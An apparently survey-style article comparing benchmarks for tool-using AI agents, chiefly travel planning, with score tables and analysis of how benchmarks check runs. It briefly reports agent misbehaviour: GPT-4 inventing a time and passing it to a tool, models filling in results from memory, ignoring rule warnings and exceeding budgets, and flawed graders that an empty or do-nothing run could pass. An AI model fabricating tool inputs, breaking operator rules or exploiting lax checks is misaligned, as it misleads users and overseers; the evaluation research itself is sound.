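| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.1% | 19.6% | 49.2% | 54.2% |

For Qwen3.6-27B, average case accuracy across the two domains rose from 28.6% to 47.3%. Tree search without the shared record reached 38.2%, so search alone accounted for about half of the gain.

With search, Qwen3.6-27B got more shopping carts right than Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 56.2% on the leaderboard. That comparison favours the smaller model because it could discard bad plans before submitting one. Search also requires actions that the agent can undo or simulate. For example, it can rearrange a draft itinerary freely, but it can't try out a non-refundable booking.

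Small differences in these scores mean little. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) ran small models repeatedly on DeepPlanning's travel tasks with its own harness and treated any difference below 3.5 points between two four-run averages as noise. By that standard, *HyperMCTS*'s lead over the best competing method is clear for Qwen3.6-27B (7.3 points) but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2.3 points).

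### Requirements that change

In DeepPlanning, the user makes one request and never changes it. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate a user who, like real travellers, adds wishes, withdraws them and asks for things that turn out to be impossible. The agent has 18 tools for attractions, hotels, flights, trains, restaurants and general tasks such as estimating travel times. A conversation can last up to 15 user turns and involve more than 150 tool calls.

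The requirements come from about 40 categories, such as hotel price, cancellation policy and cuisine. For each way of phrasing a requirement, Shen and colleagues wrote one function that finds all the items that satisfy it and another that checks a single item. They then built chains of up to three increasingly strict versions of a requirement. A user might first ask for a hotel under 600 yuan, then under 500, then under 400.

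Unlike DeepPlanning, which leaves one optimal solution, Shen and colleagues deliberately leave many. They require that at least four to ten suitable candidates remain for every day of the trip after the constraints are applied. The agent can therefore choose among several hotels or restaurants, but its choices must fit together.

| Difficulty | Trip length | Cities | User constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
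| Easy | 2–5 days | 2 | 2–6 |
| Middle | 3–7 days | 2 or 3 | 7–10 |
| Hard | 3–10 days | 2 or 3 | 11–14 |

The hard tasks come in four kinds:

- Long conversations: the user starts with fewer requirements and changes them in small steps.
- Infeasible requests: two to four requirements become impossible to meet, and the user later withdraws the last change to each.
- Ambiguous requests: the user is vague and states a preference clearly only after the agent makes a mistake or asks.
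- Two plans: the user switches between two similar itineraries and may ask the agent to merge them.

The three travellers might lower their budget from 3,000 to 2,800 yuan partway through, making their request infeasible. The agent should then tell them that no trip fits. When they raise the budget back to 3,000 yuan, it should return to hotel A and train T1 and still meet all their other requirements.

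Besides the user's requirements, each plan has to meet 12 general constraints. Four concern basic feasibility, such as using only places that exist in the database, and eight concern sound planning, such as choosing sensible routes and respecting opening hours. Under strict scoring, a plan must meet every constraint and user requirement. Under loose scoring, it must still be feasible, but it may violate up to two planning constraints and one user requirement. GPT-5.2 with thinking performed best, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking.

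| Tasks | GPT-5.2, loose | GPT-5.2, strict | DeepSeek-V3.2, loose | DeepSeek-V3.2, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 49% | 71% | 31% |
| Middle | 55% | 13% | 41% | 9% |
| Hard: long conversations | 44% | 14% | 36% | 2% |
| Hard: infeasible requests | 18% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Hard: ambiguous requests | 20% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| Hard: two plans | 36% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All tasks | 45.0% | 18.5% | 40.0% | 10.5% |

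On the middle tasks, 42% of GPT-5.2's runs met the looser standard but not the strict one. Their plans were feasible but had one to three violations, so the strict score alone would make the model look much further from success than it was. On easy tasks, which model is ahead depends on the standard.

No model in the comparison fully solved any task with infeasible or ambiguous requests. The published averages imply that each hard group has only 50 tasks, so a model that scored zero could still have a true success rate of a few per cent. Under loose scoring, however, the drop from 44% on long conversations to 18% on infeasible requests is too large to be chance.

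To separate the effect of the conversation from that of the requirements, Shen and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3.2 everything in a single message. Its loose score rose from 40.0% to 46.3%, but its strict score stayed at about 10%. They report a gap of more than 20 points on the two hardest groups, but their figures for the main setup show at most 12 points for any group. A gap above 20 points appears only when the simulated user never points out mistakes, and those runs seem to have covered about a quarter of the tasks.

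The effect also depended on the kind of constraint. For global constraints, such as keeping all visits within opening hours or putting attractions in a sensible order, a single message worked better than a conversation by about 10 points on average. For local constraints, such as cuisine or a hotel's cancellation policy, a conversation worked as well or better. This is probably because an agent can fix a wrong restaurant by replacing it, but each replacement may disturb the route, the timing and the total cost.

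Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, test newer models on a similar problem and spell out which constraints should carry over. If $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the set of hard constraints in force at turn $t$, then

$$\mathcal{H}_t = (\mathcal{H}_{t-1} \cup \Delta_t^{+}) \setminus \Delta_t^{-},$$

where $\Delta_t^{+}$ contains the constraints that the user has just added and $\Delta_t^{-}$ those that the user has revised or cancelled. Everything else stays in force, even if nobody mentions it again. If the three travellers ask for a later return train, the free cancellation still applies. The benchmark updates soft preferences, such as a slow pace or little walking, in the same way.

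The benchmark has 153 conversations with 570 user turns. At each turn, the agent must produce a plan, ask for clarification or report that no solution exists, and a plan earns no credit when one of the other responses was right. Chen and colleagues tested 18 models in 2026 and found that the models sometimes got each of these decisions wrong and often dropped earlier requirements. Gemma-4-31B, one of the smaller models, was best at choosing the right kind of response and at carrying out new requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at continuing to satisfy earlier ones.

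Chen and colleagues also had language models play the traveller and rate each activity for fatigue, time pressure and comfort. Agents tended to produce plans that were possible but exhausting. A rule can check that a plan allows enough time for each transfer, but it's harder to write one that detects a tiring day.

### Finding the best plan among thousands

In each of the 281 COMPASS tasks, the agent must meet a set of constraints and also do as well as possible on a goal that a program can measure, such as the lowest total price or the largest number of wishes met from a list. Of these tasks, 142 need only a hotel, 69 need a hotel and a flight, and 70 need a hotel, a flight and a permit for a hike or guided tour. The permit's available dates determine the travel dates, which in turn limit the choice of flights and hotels.

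The agent has 18 tools and access to more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. It talks to a simulated user, played by GPT-5, who may reveal some constraints only later in the conversation. Most tasks end up with seven or eight constraints.

To find the right answers, Qin and colleagues run a program that checks every combination in the database, discards those that violate a constraint and ranks the rest. They report the feasibility rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agent's plan meets every constraint, and the optimality rate, which is the share in which the plan is also among the best 5% or 10% of feasible plans. That standard varies considerably across three of their sample tasks.

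| Sample task | Feasible plans | Best plan | Plans in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest six nights near Death Valley, at most $1,400 | 51 | $1,062.60 | 2 |
| Cheapest flight and hotel from New York to Yosemite, at most $1,500 | 1,800 | $1,160.50 | 90 |
| Flight, hotel and guided tour at Arches, with as many of seven wishes as possible | 19,589 | five of seven wishes | 979 |

A plan in the top 5% can therefore still be noticeably worse than the best one, especially when there are thousands of feasible plans. On the Yosemite task, an agent could also stay within the budget while spending $339.50 more than necessary.

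Commercial models found feasible plans in 70–90% of the tasks but found one in the top group in only 20–50%. The simulated users asked explicitly for the cheapest or best option, so unclear instructions don't explain the gap. The open Qwen3 models often couldn't find any feasible plan once a task included a flight. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually still found one when the task combined a hotel and a flight, but their plans were less often among the best.

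Qin and colleagues argue that agents look at too few options. They measured search effort as the number of different valid calls in a run, and found that stronger models searched more and retrieved more offers. Faulty calls were not the main problem for the stronger models. Calls that could not run made up 0.51% of calls by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45% by GPT-5, compared with 12.03% by the small model Qwen3-8B.

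The Yosemite task shows why search effort might matter. The user wants four days at any time in August, which allows 28 start dates. Each flight or hotel search takes one specific pair of dates, so covering the whole month takes at least 56 searches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 different calls in a run, so it will often miss the best offer unless it guesses well which dates are cheap.

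The correlation across models doesn't prove that more searching would help, since a stronger model may be better at everything. In the runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than 30 calls, it was less likely to find a top plan. It may have had trouble comparing so many results, as Qin and colleagues suggest. Those runs may also have been on harder tasks, which need more searches and fail more often for other reasons.

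Letting the model write code gives better evidence. A short program can loop over all 28 dates and compare the totals, so the model does not have to read every offer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write and run such programs, it reached the top 10% in 66% of tasks, up from 57%. It also searched more often without a drop in its success rate.

An agent can also search more cleverly. In one test, Qin and colleagues asked for the cheapest five-day trip to Yellowstone in August. GPT-5 checked the calendar, chose departures between Tuesday and Friday because it expected lower prices, and sampled dates early, midway and late in the month. Midweek trips were cheaper on average in the database. Claude Sonnet 4 searched only two dates, without giving a reason, and then proposed a hotel stay that didn't match the flights. This is a single example with 2025 models, but in one run the agent both missed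 most of the options and chose an infeasible plan from the rest.

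## Rules on how the calls may be made

The rating, arrival time and budget are requirements for the finished trip, but whoever runs the agent may also restrict how it works. For example, a travel agency might allow only three hotel lookups because it pays a fee for each one, or it might require a validator check before any booking. A program can check the trip requirements by reading the plan, but it needs the trajectory to check these rules, because an agent can propose hotel A and train T1 whether or not it followed the rules.

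### Twelve types of rule

*CCTU*, a benchmark from March 2026, has 12 types of rule in four dimensions. The examples below apply them to the trip for three.

| Dimension | What the rule limits | Example for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | rounds of interaction | answer by the fifth message |
| Resource | total calls | make at most ten calls |
| Resource | calls to one tool | look up at most three hotels |
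| Behaviour | order of calls | look up a hotel before adding up its price |
| Behaviour | calls that must go together | search for both trains in the same message |
| Behaviour | number of simultaneous calls | send at most three calls at once |
| Toolset | available tools and parameters | do not invent a washing-machine filter |
| Toolset | required parameters | give a check-out date in every hotel search |
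| Toolset | parameter types | write the number of rooms as 2, not "two" |
| Response | length | answer in at most 60 words |
| Response | format | present the plan as a table |
| Response | content | include the train number |

The response rules apply to the answer, but only to its form. A short table that recommends hotel C can satisfy all three.

The careful run can follow all twelve rules, since its eight calls fit into four messages of at most three calls each and it answers in the fifth. If the agency allowed only two calls at once, an agent that looks up all three hotels would need six messages. The rules together would then forbid the careful run, even though each is reasonable alone.

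In *CCTU*, a program checks every message against the rules and sends the agent an explanation of any violation. It ignores calls beyond the total limit, withdraws a tool that has reached its own limit, rejects a call made out of order, and makes the agent rewrite any answer that is in the wrong form. The run ends when the agent reaches the limit on rounds.

The 200 cases come from an older dataset of questions that agents answer with tools. The language model Qwen3-32B produced a correct solution for each question. Every case already had toolset rules. The researchers then added each of the other rule types with a probability of 50% if it suited the question and the solution. Each case has between four and twelve rule types, with an average of seven. Human reviewers corrected 44 cases and the checking code of 54. One case had required an answer that was valid JSON (a strict data format)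 and also ended with a full stop, which is impossible.

One sample question asks which is older, the telephone or a monument that the agent must identify through a chain of clues leading from Plato to the Liberty Bell. The agent has 20 rounds. It may make only one call to the tool that identifies philosophers, and must do so before looking up any biography. Its answer must end with a full stop. If it omits the full stop but adds it after the warning, the case counts towards the solve rate but not the perfect solve rate.

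| Model | Solved, thinking | Perfectly solved, thinking | Solved, no thinking | Perfectly solved, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 18.2% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.8% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.2% | 14.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20.3% | 14.8% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.8% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.3% | 10.5% | 19.0% | 10.2% |
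| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 9.0% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 8.2% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 10.7% |

Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of the cases. A case has seven types of rule on average, so a model can follow each type most of the time and still break at least one rule in most cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 broke a rule in 86.8% of cases, but if its errors were independent, it would have followed each type about 75% of the time.

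The questions are also hard in themselves, and the results don't include the same cases without the rules, so DeepSeek's scores give only a rough idea of how much the rules matter. DeepSeek broke no rule in about 13% of cases and perfectly solved 6.5% to 9.0%, so it answered between half and two thirds of the questions correctly when it kept every rule. The rules therefore seem to have been the larger obstacle for DeepSeek, although the cases in which it broke none were probably also easier.

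The warnings had a limited effect. With thinking, the nine models averaged 12.3% on the perfect solve rate and 21.9% on the solve rate, so corrected violations account for less than ten points. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its violations, the other models less than 60%, and o3 only 18.6%. Some violations are hard to repair because calls the agent has already used can't be recovered. In other cases, the model ignored the warning. For example, Seed-2.0-Pro was warned to call certain tools in parallel, but it reasoned that it had already called one of them and did not need to do so again.

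GPT-5.2 had the highest perfect solve rate because it broke fewer rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most cases because it was better at recovering. Claude is the better choice when breaking a rule has no lasting effect, as with a badly formatted answer, but GPT-5.2 is better when a customer must confirm before the agent pays.

### Rules about order

The rules that models broke most often in *CCTU* concerned resources and the response, especially the total number of calls. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, found something different when they tested whether agents follow a procedure. They write their rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen before or after what. A rule for the trip could be

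$$\mathsf{G}(\text{calculator} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{validator}).$$

Here $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every point in the run" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some later point", so a validator call must follow every calculator call. An agent that switches to a cheaper train and recalculates the total must validate the new plan. The harness can't enforce this rule during the run, because the validator call might still come. It can enforce a rule that a lookup comes before the calculation, by refusing any calculator call made before the lookup.

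The 12 types of task need between 2 and 50 calls to tools that have names like `tool_a` and do simple arithmetic. The seven models, all open, followed 86% to 98% of the rules on how often to call each tool, but only 11% to 69% of the rules on the overall order of calls. The numbers of calls were probably easier to get right than in *CCTU* because the procedure largely determined them.

Models often broke the order and still gave the right answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order but answered correctly 94.4% of the time. The checks come from a single reference run, so part of that order may have been unnecessary. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models also send dependent calls together or fill in results from memory. That works for simple arithmetic, but an agent can't guess whether a hotel has free rooms.

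They also tested a harness that blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. Compliance, scored from 0 to 1, rose for five of the seven models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, going from 0.60 to 0.87. Correct answers rose by only 1.9 points on average. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, was the worst setting for four models.

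When agents follow real procedures from manuals, their usual mistake is to leave out a call. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turned manuals of up to 16,644 words into 285 tasks with rules that a program can check. In a hardware-purchasing task, the agent has to check the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch an item, and it must not order an item that is in stock. Of the 10,895 checks that six models failed, 76% failed because a necessary call was missing. This figure includes calls with the wrong arguments, so some agents may have called the right tool for the wrong item. A limit on the number of calls doesn't prevent this mistake and may encourage it.

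### What calls and turns cost

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning led the travel tasks in DeepPlanning. It made about 224 calls per task and tended to make them step by step, while GPT-5.1 at high reasoning bundled several calls into each message. GPT-5.2 scored 12.7% higher but took nearly ten times as many turns.

Turns cost money because the model reads the whole history again each time. Suppose an agent makes $K$ calls, each returning $r$ tokens (pieces of text), spread evenly over $n$ turns, and then answers. Over the whole run, the model reads

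$$\frac{rK(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of results. With the same calls and ten times the turns, it reads almost ten times as much. If every call in the trip returned 1,000 tokens, the model would read 36,000 tokens of results when making the eight calls one by one, and 24,000 when sending the searches together and then the lookups together.

Newer models show the same relationship. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in real products, models that made more calls per turn, such as GLM-5.2, usually used fewer tokens. Grok-4.5 made 2.06 calls per turn and used 1.12 million tokens per task, while Seed-2.1-Pro made 1.80 and used 1.25 million.

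GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 are different models, so comparing them doesn't show that working one step at a time produces better plans. *Gaia2* (2026) tested three models, changing only whether the harness allowed simultaneous calls. Allowing simultaneous calls cut time and tokens, changed success by between −6.3 and +3.0 points, and left the models' ranking the same. In *W&D* (2026), a study of web research agents, three calls per turn gave better results than one. GPT-5.2's advantage in DeepPlanning therefore probably came from something else, such as checking more or reasoning better.

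Thinking can reduce the number of calls. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer calls in fewer turns and still scored higher.

| Model | Calls per task | Turns per task | Composite score | Fully correct plans | Calls per correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 79.5 | 16.9 | 63.1% | 6.7% | 1,187 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 72.9 | 12.5 | 75.1% | 22.7% | 321 |
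| GPT-5.2 (high) | about 224 | not given | 85.8% | 35.0% | 640 |

The last column is the number of calls per task divided by the share of correct plans. By this measure, Claude with thinking is twice as efficient as GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that planning ahead reduces trial and error. The gain only helps a user who can recognise a correct plan and discard the others, and the figures don't account for the computation used in thinking.

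A benchmark can also score whether an agent bundles the right calls. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, compares an agent's messages with those of a reference run. Low recall means that the agent sent independent calls one by one, and low precision means that it bundled calls before their inputs existed. The score depends heavily on the reference. Suppose the reference for the trip sends the three searches and then the three lookups. An agent that sends the hotel search alone and then the other five calls together makes no mistake, but its precision is zero because its one bundle mixes calls from two groups. The toolkit accepts several reference runs and uses the one that fits best, which avoids this problem if one of them takes that route.

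### When a call limit punishes checking

With a limit of five calls, the careful agent in the trip example fails, while the agent that skips the lookups and picks hotel C stays within the limit. If a benchmark scored only the number of calls, the wrong plan would look more efficient.

A tight limit has the same effect on real tasks. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gave an agent based on DeepSeek V4-Flash limits of 10 to 50 calls for answering questions from a database. On the larger set of 258 questions, 118 runs hit the 10-call limit before the agent was ready to answer, compared with 11 at the 30-call limit. Accuracy rose steeply as the limit increased to 30 calls, then stayed level.

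The harness can impose a limit that nobody intended to test. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), success fell by 6.2 points when tasks grew from 2 to 14 calls, but by 91.2 points when they grew to 30. At 30 calls, most runs used up the harness's budget after a median of 20 calls, before they reached the limit on calls. The scores alone therefore don't show whether agents can handle 30 calls, because in most runs the agents didn't get to make all 30.

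Limits are a fairer test when the agent knows about them and can still make the necessary checks within them. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) gives agents one budget for several problems, shows them how much remains, and counts only problem-solving actions, not routine file operations. A travel benchmark could likewise exempt calls to its validator.

An agent that knows its limit may still exceed it. Most models in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) made fewer calls when each call cost more, but they still systematically exceeded their budgets. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five strong agents to estimate at each step how much more budget they needed. The accuracy of their estimates correlated only weakly with their performance on the tasks (about 0.35).

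*CARE-PO* (2026) attributes excess calls to training that rewards only a correct final answer, which makes extra exploration worthwhile however many calls it takes. Rewarding models for making fewer calls can overcorrect. Partway through training with a conventional reward of this type, a 27-billion-parameter model drifted towards making no calls. This didn't happen when the researchers set a separate reference budget for each task based on its difficulty.

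### Benchmarks that put a price on tools

Some recent benchmarks give each tool a price and score agents on the cost of the tools they choose. In a travel-planning task, this cost is separate from the price of the trip, so an agent could spend a lot on calls to find a cheap hotel.

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to complete a travel task in a fixed sequence of steps. Each step has its own tool, which costs between 15 and 25 units, and other tools perform several consecutive steps in one call. If there is a combined tool for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, a task with $n$ steps has $2^{n-1} - 1$ possible routes, which is 15 for five steps and 127 for eight. GPT-5 took the cheapest route in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 83.7% and 35.2%. Both still finished more than 90% of the tasks.

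The missed savings were tiny, however. A combined tool costs the sum of its parts plus a small random amount, so all the sensible routes cost nearly the same. On five-step tasks, which cost about 100 units, GPT-5 overspent by an average of 0.06 units. A simple rule that always picked the single-step or combined tool with the lowest average cost overspent by only 0.27. Models did better when the researchers increased the random differences. The drop from 95.5% to 74.8% therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of comparing many nearly equal sums, and is a poor measure of how much money an agent would waste.

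*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models priced alternatives for tasks that all five had already planned correctly. The models had to write the correct plan with the lowest cost, without carrying it out.

| Model | Correct plans | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 12.54 |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 13.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5% | 13.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 14.40 |
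| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.5% | 15.40 |

Sun and colleagues see signs of economic rationality in the strongest models. The models that were right most often were also cheaper. But every model failed some tasks that it had solved before the researchers added prices and alternatives, although chance could explain part of this. The researchers say they used 106 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 106 gives the reported 91.2%. All the percentages fit a set of 57 tasks, in which case Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by a single task. The results also don't include the cost of the cheapest correct plans, so it is unclear how much any of the models overspent.

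In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a solution passes only if it is correct and within budget. To estimate the best possible pass rate, the researchers had a small model, GPT-5-nano, search for up to five solutions within budget for each task, and counted the task as solvable if at least one was correct. They call the result an upper bound, but a stronger model could find solutions that GPT-5-nano missed.

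*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) comes closest to distinguishing wasteful calls from checking. Its tasks set a budget and a price for each action. The right choice depends on the evidence so far, so an agent will sometimes be wrong if it always uses the cheapest tool and will waste money if it always uses the most expensive. The benchmark also varies the budget to test whether the agent's choices change with it.

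How much efficiency matters depends on what each call costs. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated online shop for a year, and calls are free. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money, earning 363 yuan of profit per call. Claude Fable 5 came second, earning 479 yuan per call with 59.9% fewer calls. At those rates, Fable 5 would have earned more than Sol only if each call cost more than about 285 yuan.

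## How a benchmark decides that a run was correct

A scoring program can examine the calls an agent made, the data it left behind, its final message, or some mixture of these, so the same run can pass on one benchmark and fail on another. To compare the designs, suppose the agent planning the trip for three also has a booking tool. The careful run now ends with a ninth call, which books hotel A, train T1 and the return train. Three other runs end with exactly the same booking:

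- The lucky run makes the three searches, picks hotel A without looking up any hotel, calculates the total and books. Nothing in its record mentions cancellation or free rooms.
- The detour run searches for trains before hotels, repeats the hotel search with a looser filter and looks up the hotels in a different order. It then calculates, validates and books, for a total of ten calls.
- The wrong-total run makes the same nine calls as the careful run but tells the travellers that the trip costs 2,190 yuan. The calculator had returned 2,910.

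Most people would accept the detour run and object to the wrong total. They would probably disagree about the lucky run, because the travellers get the right trip but the agent had no way of knowing the trip was right.

### Matching a reference sequence

The oldest design compares the agent's calls with a sequence that a person wrote in advance. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed sequence leaves no room for correcting an error or taking another valid route. It also notes that in some of these benchmarks, including API-Bank, the model continues a recorded conversation at each turn, so the test doesn't show how an agent handles its own earlier mistakes.

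In the trip example, the lucky run fails because it skips the lookups and the validator call. The detour run, which most people would accept, also fails because it makes its calls in a different order and includes an extra one. The wrong-total run, which most people would object to, passes because its calls match the reference and the program ignores the final message. ComplexFuncBench and WildToolBench allow other orders, but both can still treat the repeated hotel search as an error.

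### Accepting any equivalent tool

An agent may also choose a different tool that does the same job. This happens often in *ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,375 tools from 491 MCP servers. The benchmark groups interchangeable tools into "equal function sets" and gives credit for any tool in the right set.

They built the sets in two stages. First, a program found up to ten tools with similar descriptions for each tool, and a language model judged whether each pair did the same job. Merging the matching pairs produced 145 candidate sets. A weakness of merging is that if tool X matches Y and Y matches Z, X and Z end up in the same set even if the model never compared them.

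The second stage tested the sets on actual requests. For each request, GPT-4.1 chose every suitable tool from the ten most relevant ones, and people reviewed the borderline cases. This left 95 sets. One candidate set combined the tools for listing notes in Notion and in HackMD, two note-taking services. Someone who asks for their HackMD documents can't use the Notion tool, so the reviewers removed it and grouped two HackMD tools instead.

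For tasks that need several tools, ETOM reports an F1 score. Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's chosen tools that belong in the solution, recall $R$ is the share of the solution's tools that the agent chose, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Dong and colleagues discard tools for tasks a model can do by itself, such as simple calculators. The reference for the trip would therefore have five tools: hotel search, train search, hotel details, validator and booking. The lucky run uses three of them, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.75. The detour run and the wrong-total run use all five and score 1.

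ETOM never executes the calls, and its F1 score depends only on which tools the agent picked. A run that looked up every hotel and then booked the wrong one would still score 1, so a high score is weak evidence that the user got what they asked for.

F1 gives partial credit, so it can be much higher than case accuracy, which counts a task as correct only if the model chooses exactly the right set of tools. In one setup with Llama 3 8B, the average F1 score on single-server tasks was 74.3%, but case accuracy was 46.2%.

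### Milestones and forbidden events

Lu and colleagues designed ToolSandbox to accept any reasonable route while still checking important steps along the way. Each of its 1,032 scenarios has milestones, which are events that must happen, and some also have minefields, which are events that must not happen.

In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

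1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The agent can complete the first two milestones in either order. It can also try to send the message, get an error and then turn the service on. A program compares each milestone with each turn of the run and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. It then matches milestones to turns in the way that gives the highest average similarity while keeping the required order.

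Minefields mostly test whether an agent recognises an impossible task. In one example, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that supplies it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates time differences, which was a minefield. The full score is

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M^+} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{score}_{M^-} = 0],$$

where $\text{score}_{M^+}$ is the average similarity to the milestones and $\text{score}_{M^-}$ is the similarity to the minefields. The last factor is 1 if the agent avoided every minefield and 0 otherwise.

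For the trip, the milestones could be a hotel search, a lookup of hotel A, the correct booking in the database, and a message with the total of 2,910 yuan. A booking of hotel B or C could be a minefield. The detour run scores 1, since extra calls don't lower the score. The lucky run misses the lookup and the wrong-total run misses the message, so each scores 0.75, though their faults are quite different. If the program compared the message only loosely, as it does with the text message above, the wrong total might barely lower the score.

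These results depend on which steps the scenario's writer chooses as milestones. If the milestones left out the lookup, the lucky run would also score 1. In ToolSandbox, one expert wrote each scenario and a second played the agent to check it.

### Comparing the final database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, avoid judging the route altogether. Their agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Each task comes with the changes that a correct agent would make to the database. The scoring program applies those changes to a fresh copy and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. Some tasks also list facts that the agent must tell the customer. The reward is

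$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the two databases are identical and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact as a string of characters.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle and mention both amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up any information in any order.

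This way of checking a run works only if each task has a single correct outcome. To find ambiguous tasks, the researchers ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and examined the tasks with low success rates.

Lookups leave τ-bench's database unchanged, so Lu and colleagues overstate when they say the benchmark requires one predetermined sequence of actions. But the shop's rules let an agent modify each order only once, so it often can't undo a wrong change.

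All three runs of the trip end with the correct booking, so they pass the database comparison. The run with the wrong total fails only if the task lists 2,910 as a required fact. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most τ-bench tasks exclude the additional checks on actions and communication from the main reward.

Without the booking tool, the database comparison would be useless for the trip, because searches and lookups don't change the database and an agent that did nothing would pass. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found this problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They tested the scoring of 146 airline and banking tasks with runs whose correctness they already knew. Some runs did nothing, some were near-misses that left out one step or slightly changed one argument, and some were harmless variants with an extra lookup.

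| Result of the test | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scoring handled every test run correctly | 89 |
| Scoring rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| The empty run passed the database comparison | 24 |

In the group of 33, the scoring caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses. Of the last 24 tasks, 23 had no other check, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing or by refusing a request for the wrong reason. The scoring did not reject a harmless variant on any task, so an agent could have taken a harmless detour without losing marks.

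Researchers still use this design. For example, *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) requires an exact match with the final database in its 1,000 tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) emphasises that the comparison has the advantage of removing subjective judgement. The comparison gives the same result every time, but that result can still be wrong.

### Checking the plan with code

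DeepPlanning scores travel plans with rules instead of a reference plan. For the trip, a program would confirm that the hotel and trains exist, check each requirement, and add up the prices itself. The lucky run and the detour run pass. The wrong-total run fails because the program calculates that the items add up to 2,910 yuan.

Programs that check an agent's work can contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate checking program for each task. A language model read about 43,000 lines of code and listed suspected defects, and a second model tried to refute them. The researchers then ran counterexamples and confirmed that 27 of the 82 programs accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

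One grading program checked a data-processing task by comparing five totals, and it gave full marks even when the solution assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". Another searched the text of a statistical script for certain patterns without running it, so it accepted a solution that replaced the survival times with random numbers. Of the 158 suspected defects that remained after the second model's review, 91 made a grading program too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

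None of these tasks was a travel plan, so the error rate may not apply to DeepPlanning. But the same type of mistake probably occurs there, because a plan checker also tests only the properties its author thought of.

### Grading with a rubric

Some requests have no single right answer that a program could check. In *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), one user asks for three comfortable campgrounds in Yosemite, with driving times, a visitor centre's hours, the weather and a nearby grocery shop. The benchmark has 104 such tasks and 250 tools.

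A program first checks whether the agent's calls used existing tools, had the right format and ran without errors. The language model o4-mini then grades the run. It receives the request, a more explicit version that the agent never saw, an analysis of the dependencies, the final answer and a summary of the run. It gives six marks from 1 to 10:

- how much of the task the agent completed
- whether tool results support its claims
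- whether it chose suitable tools
- whether its arguments were accurate
- whether it respected dependencies
- whether it worked efficiently and made independent calls in parallel

The order of the criteria can influence a model's marks, so the researchers shuffle it, grade each run five times and average the results.

The overall score gives equal weight to four parts, one of which is the simple checks on the calls. This inflates the scores of weak models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.428 overall, and more than half of that came from making calls that were valid and ran. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.749, among the 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

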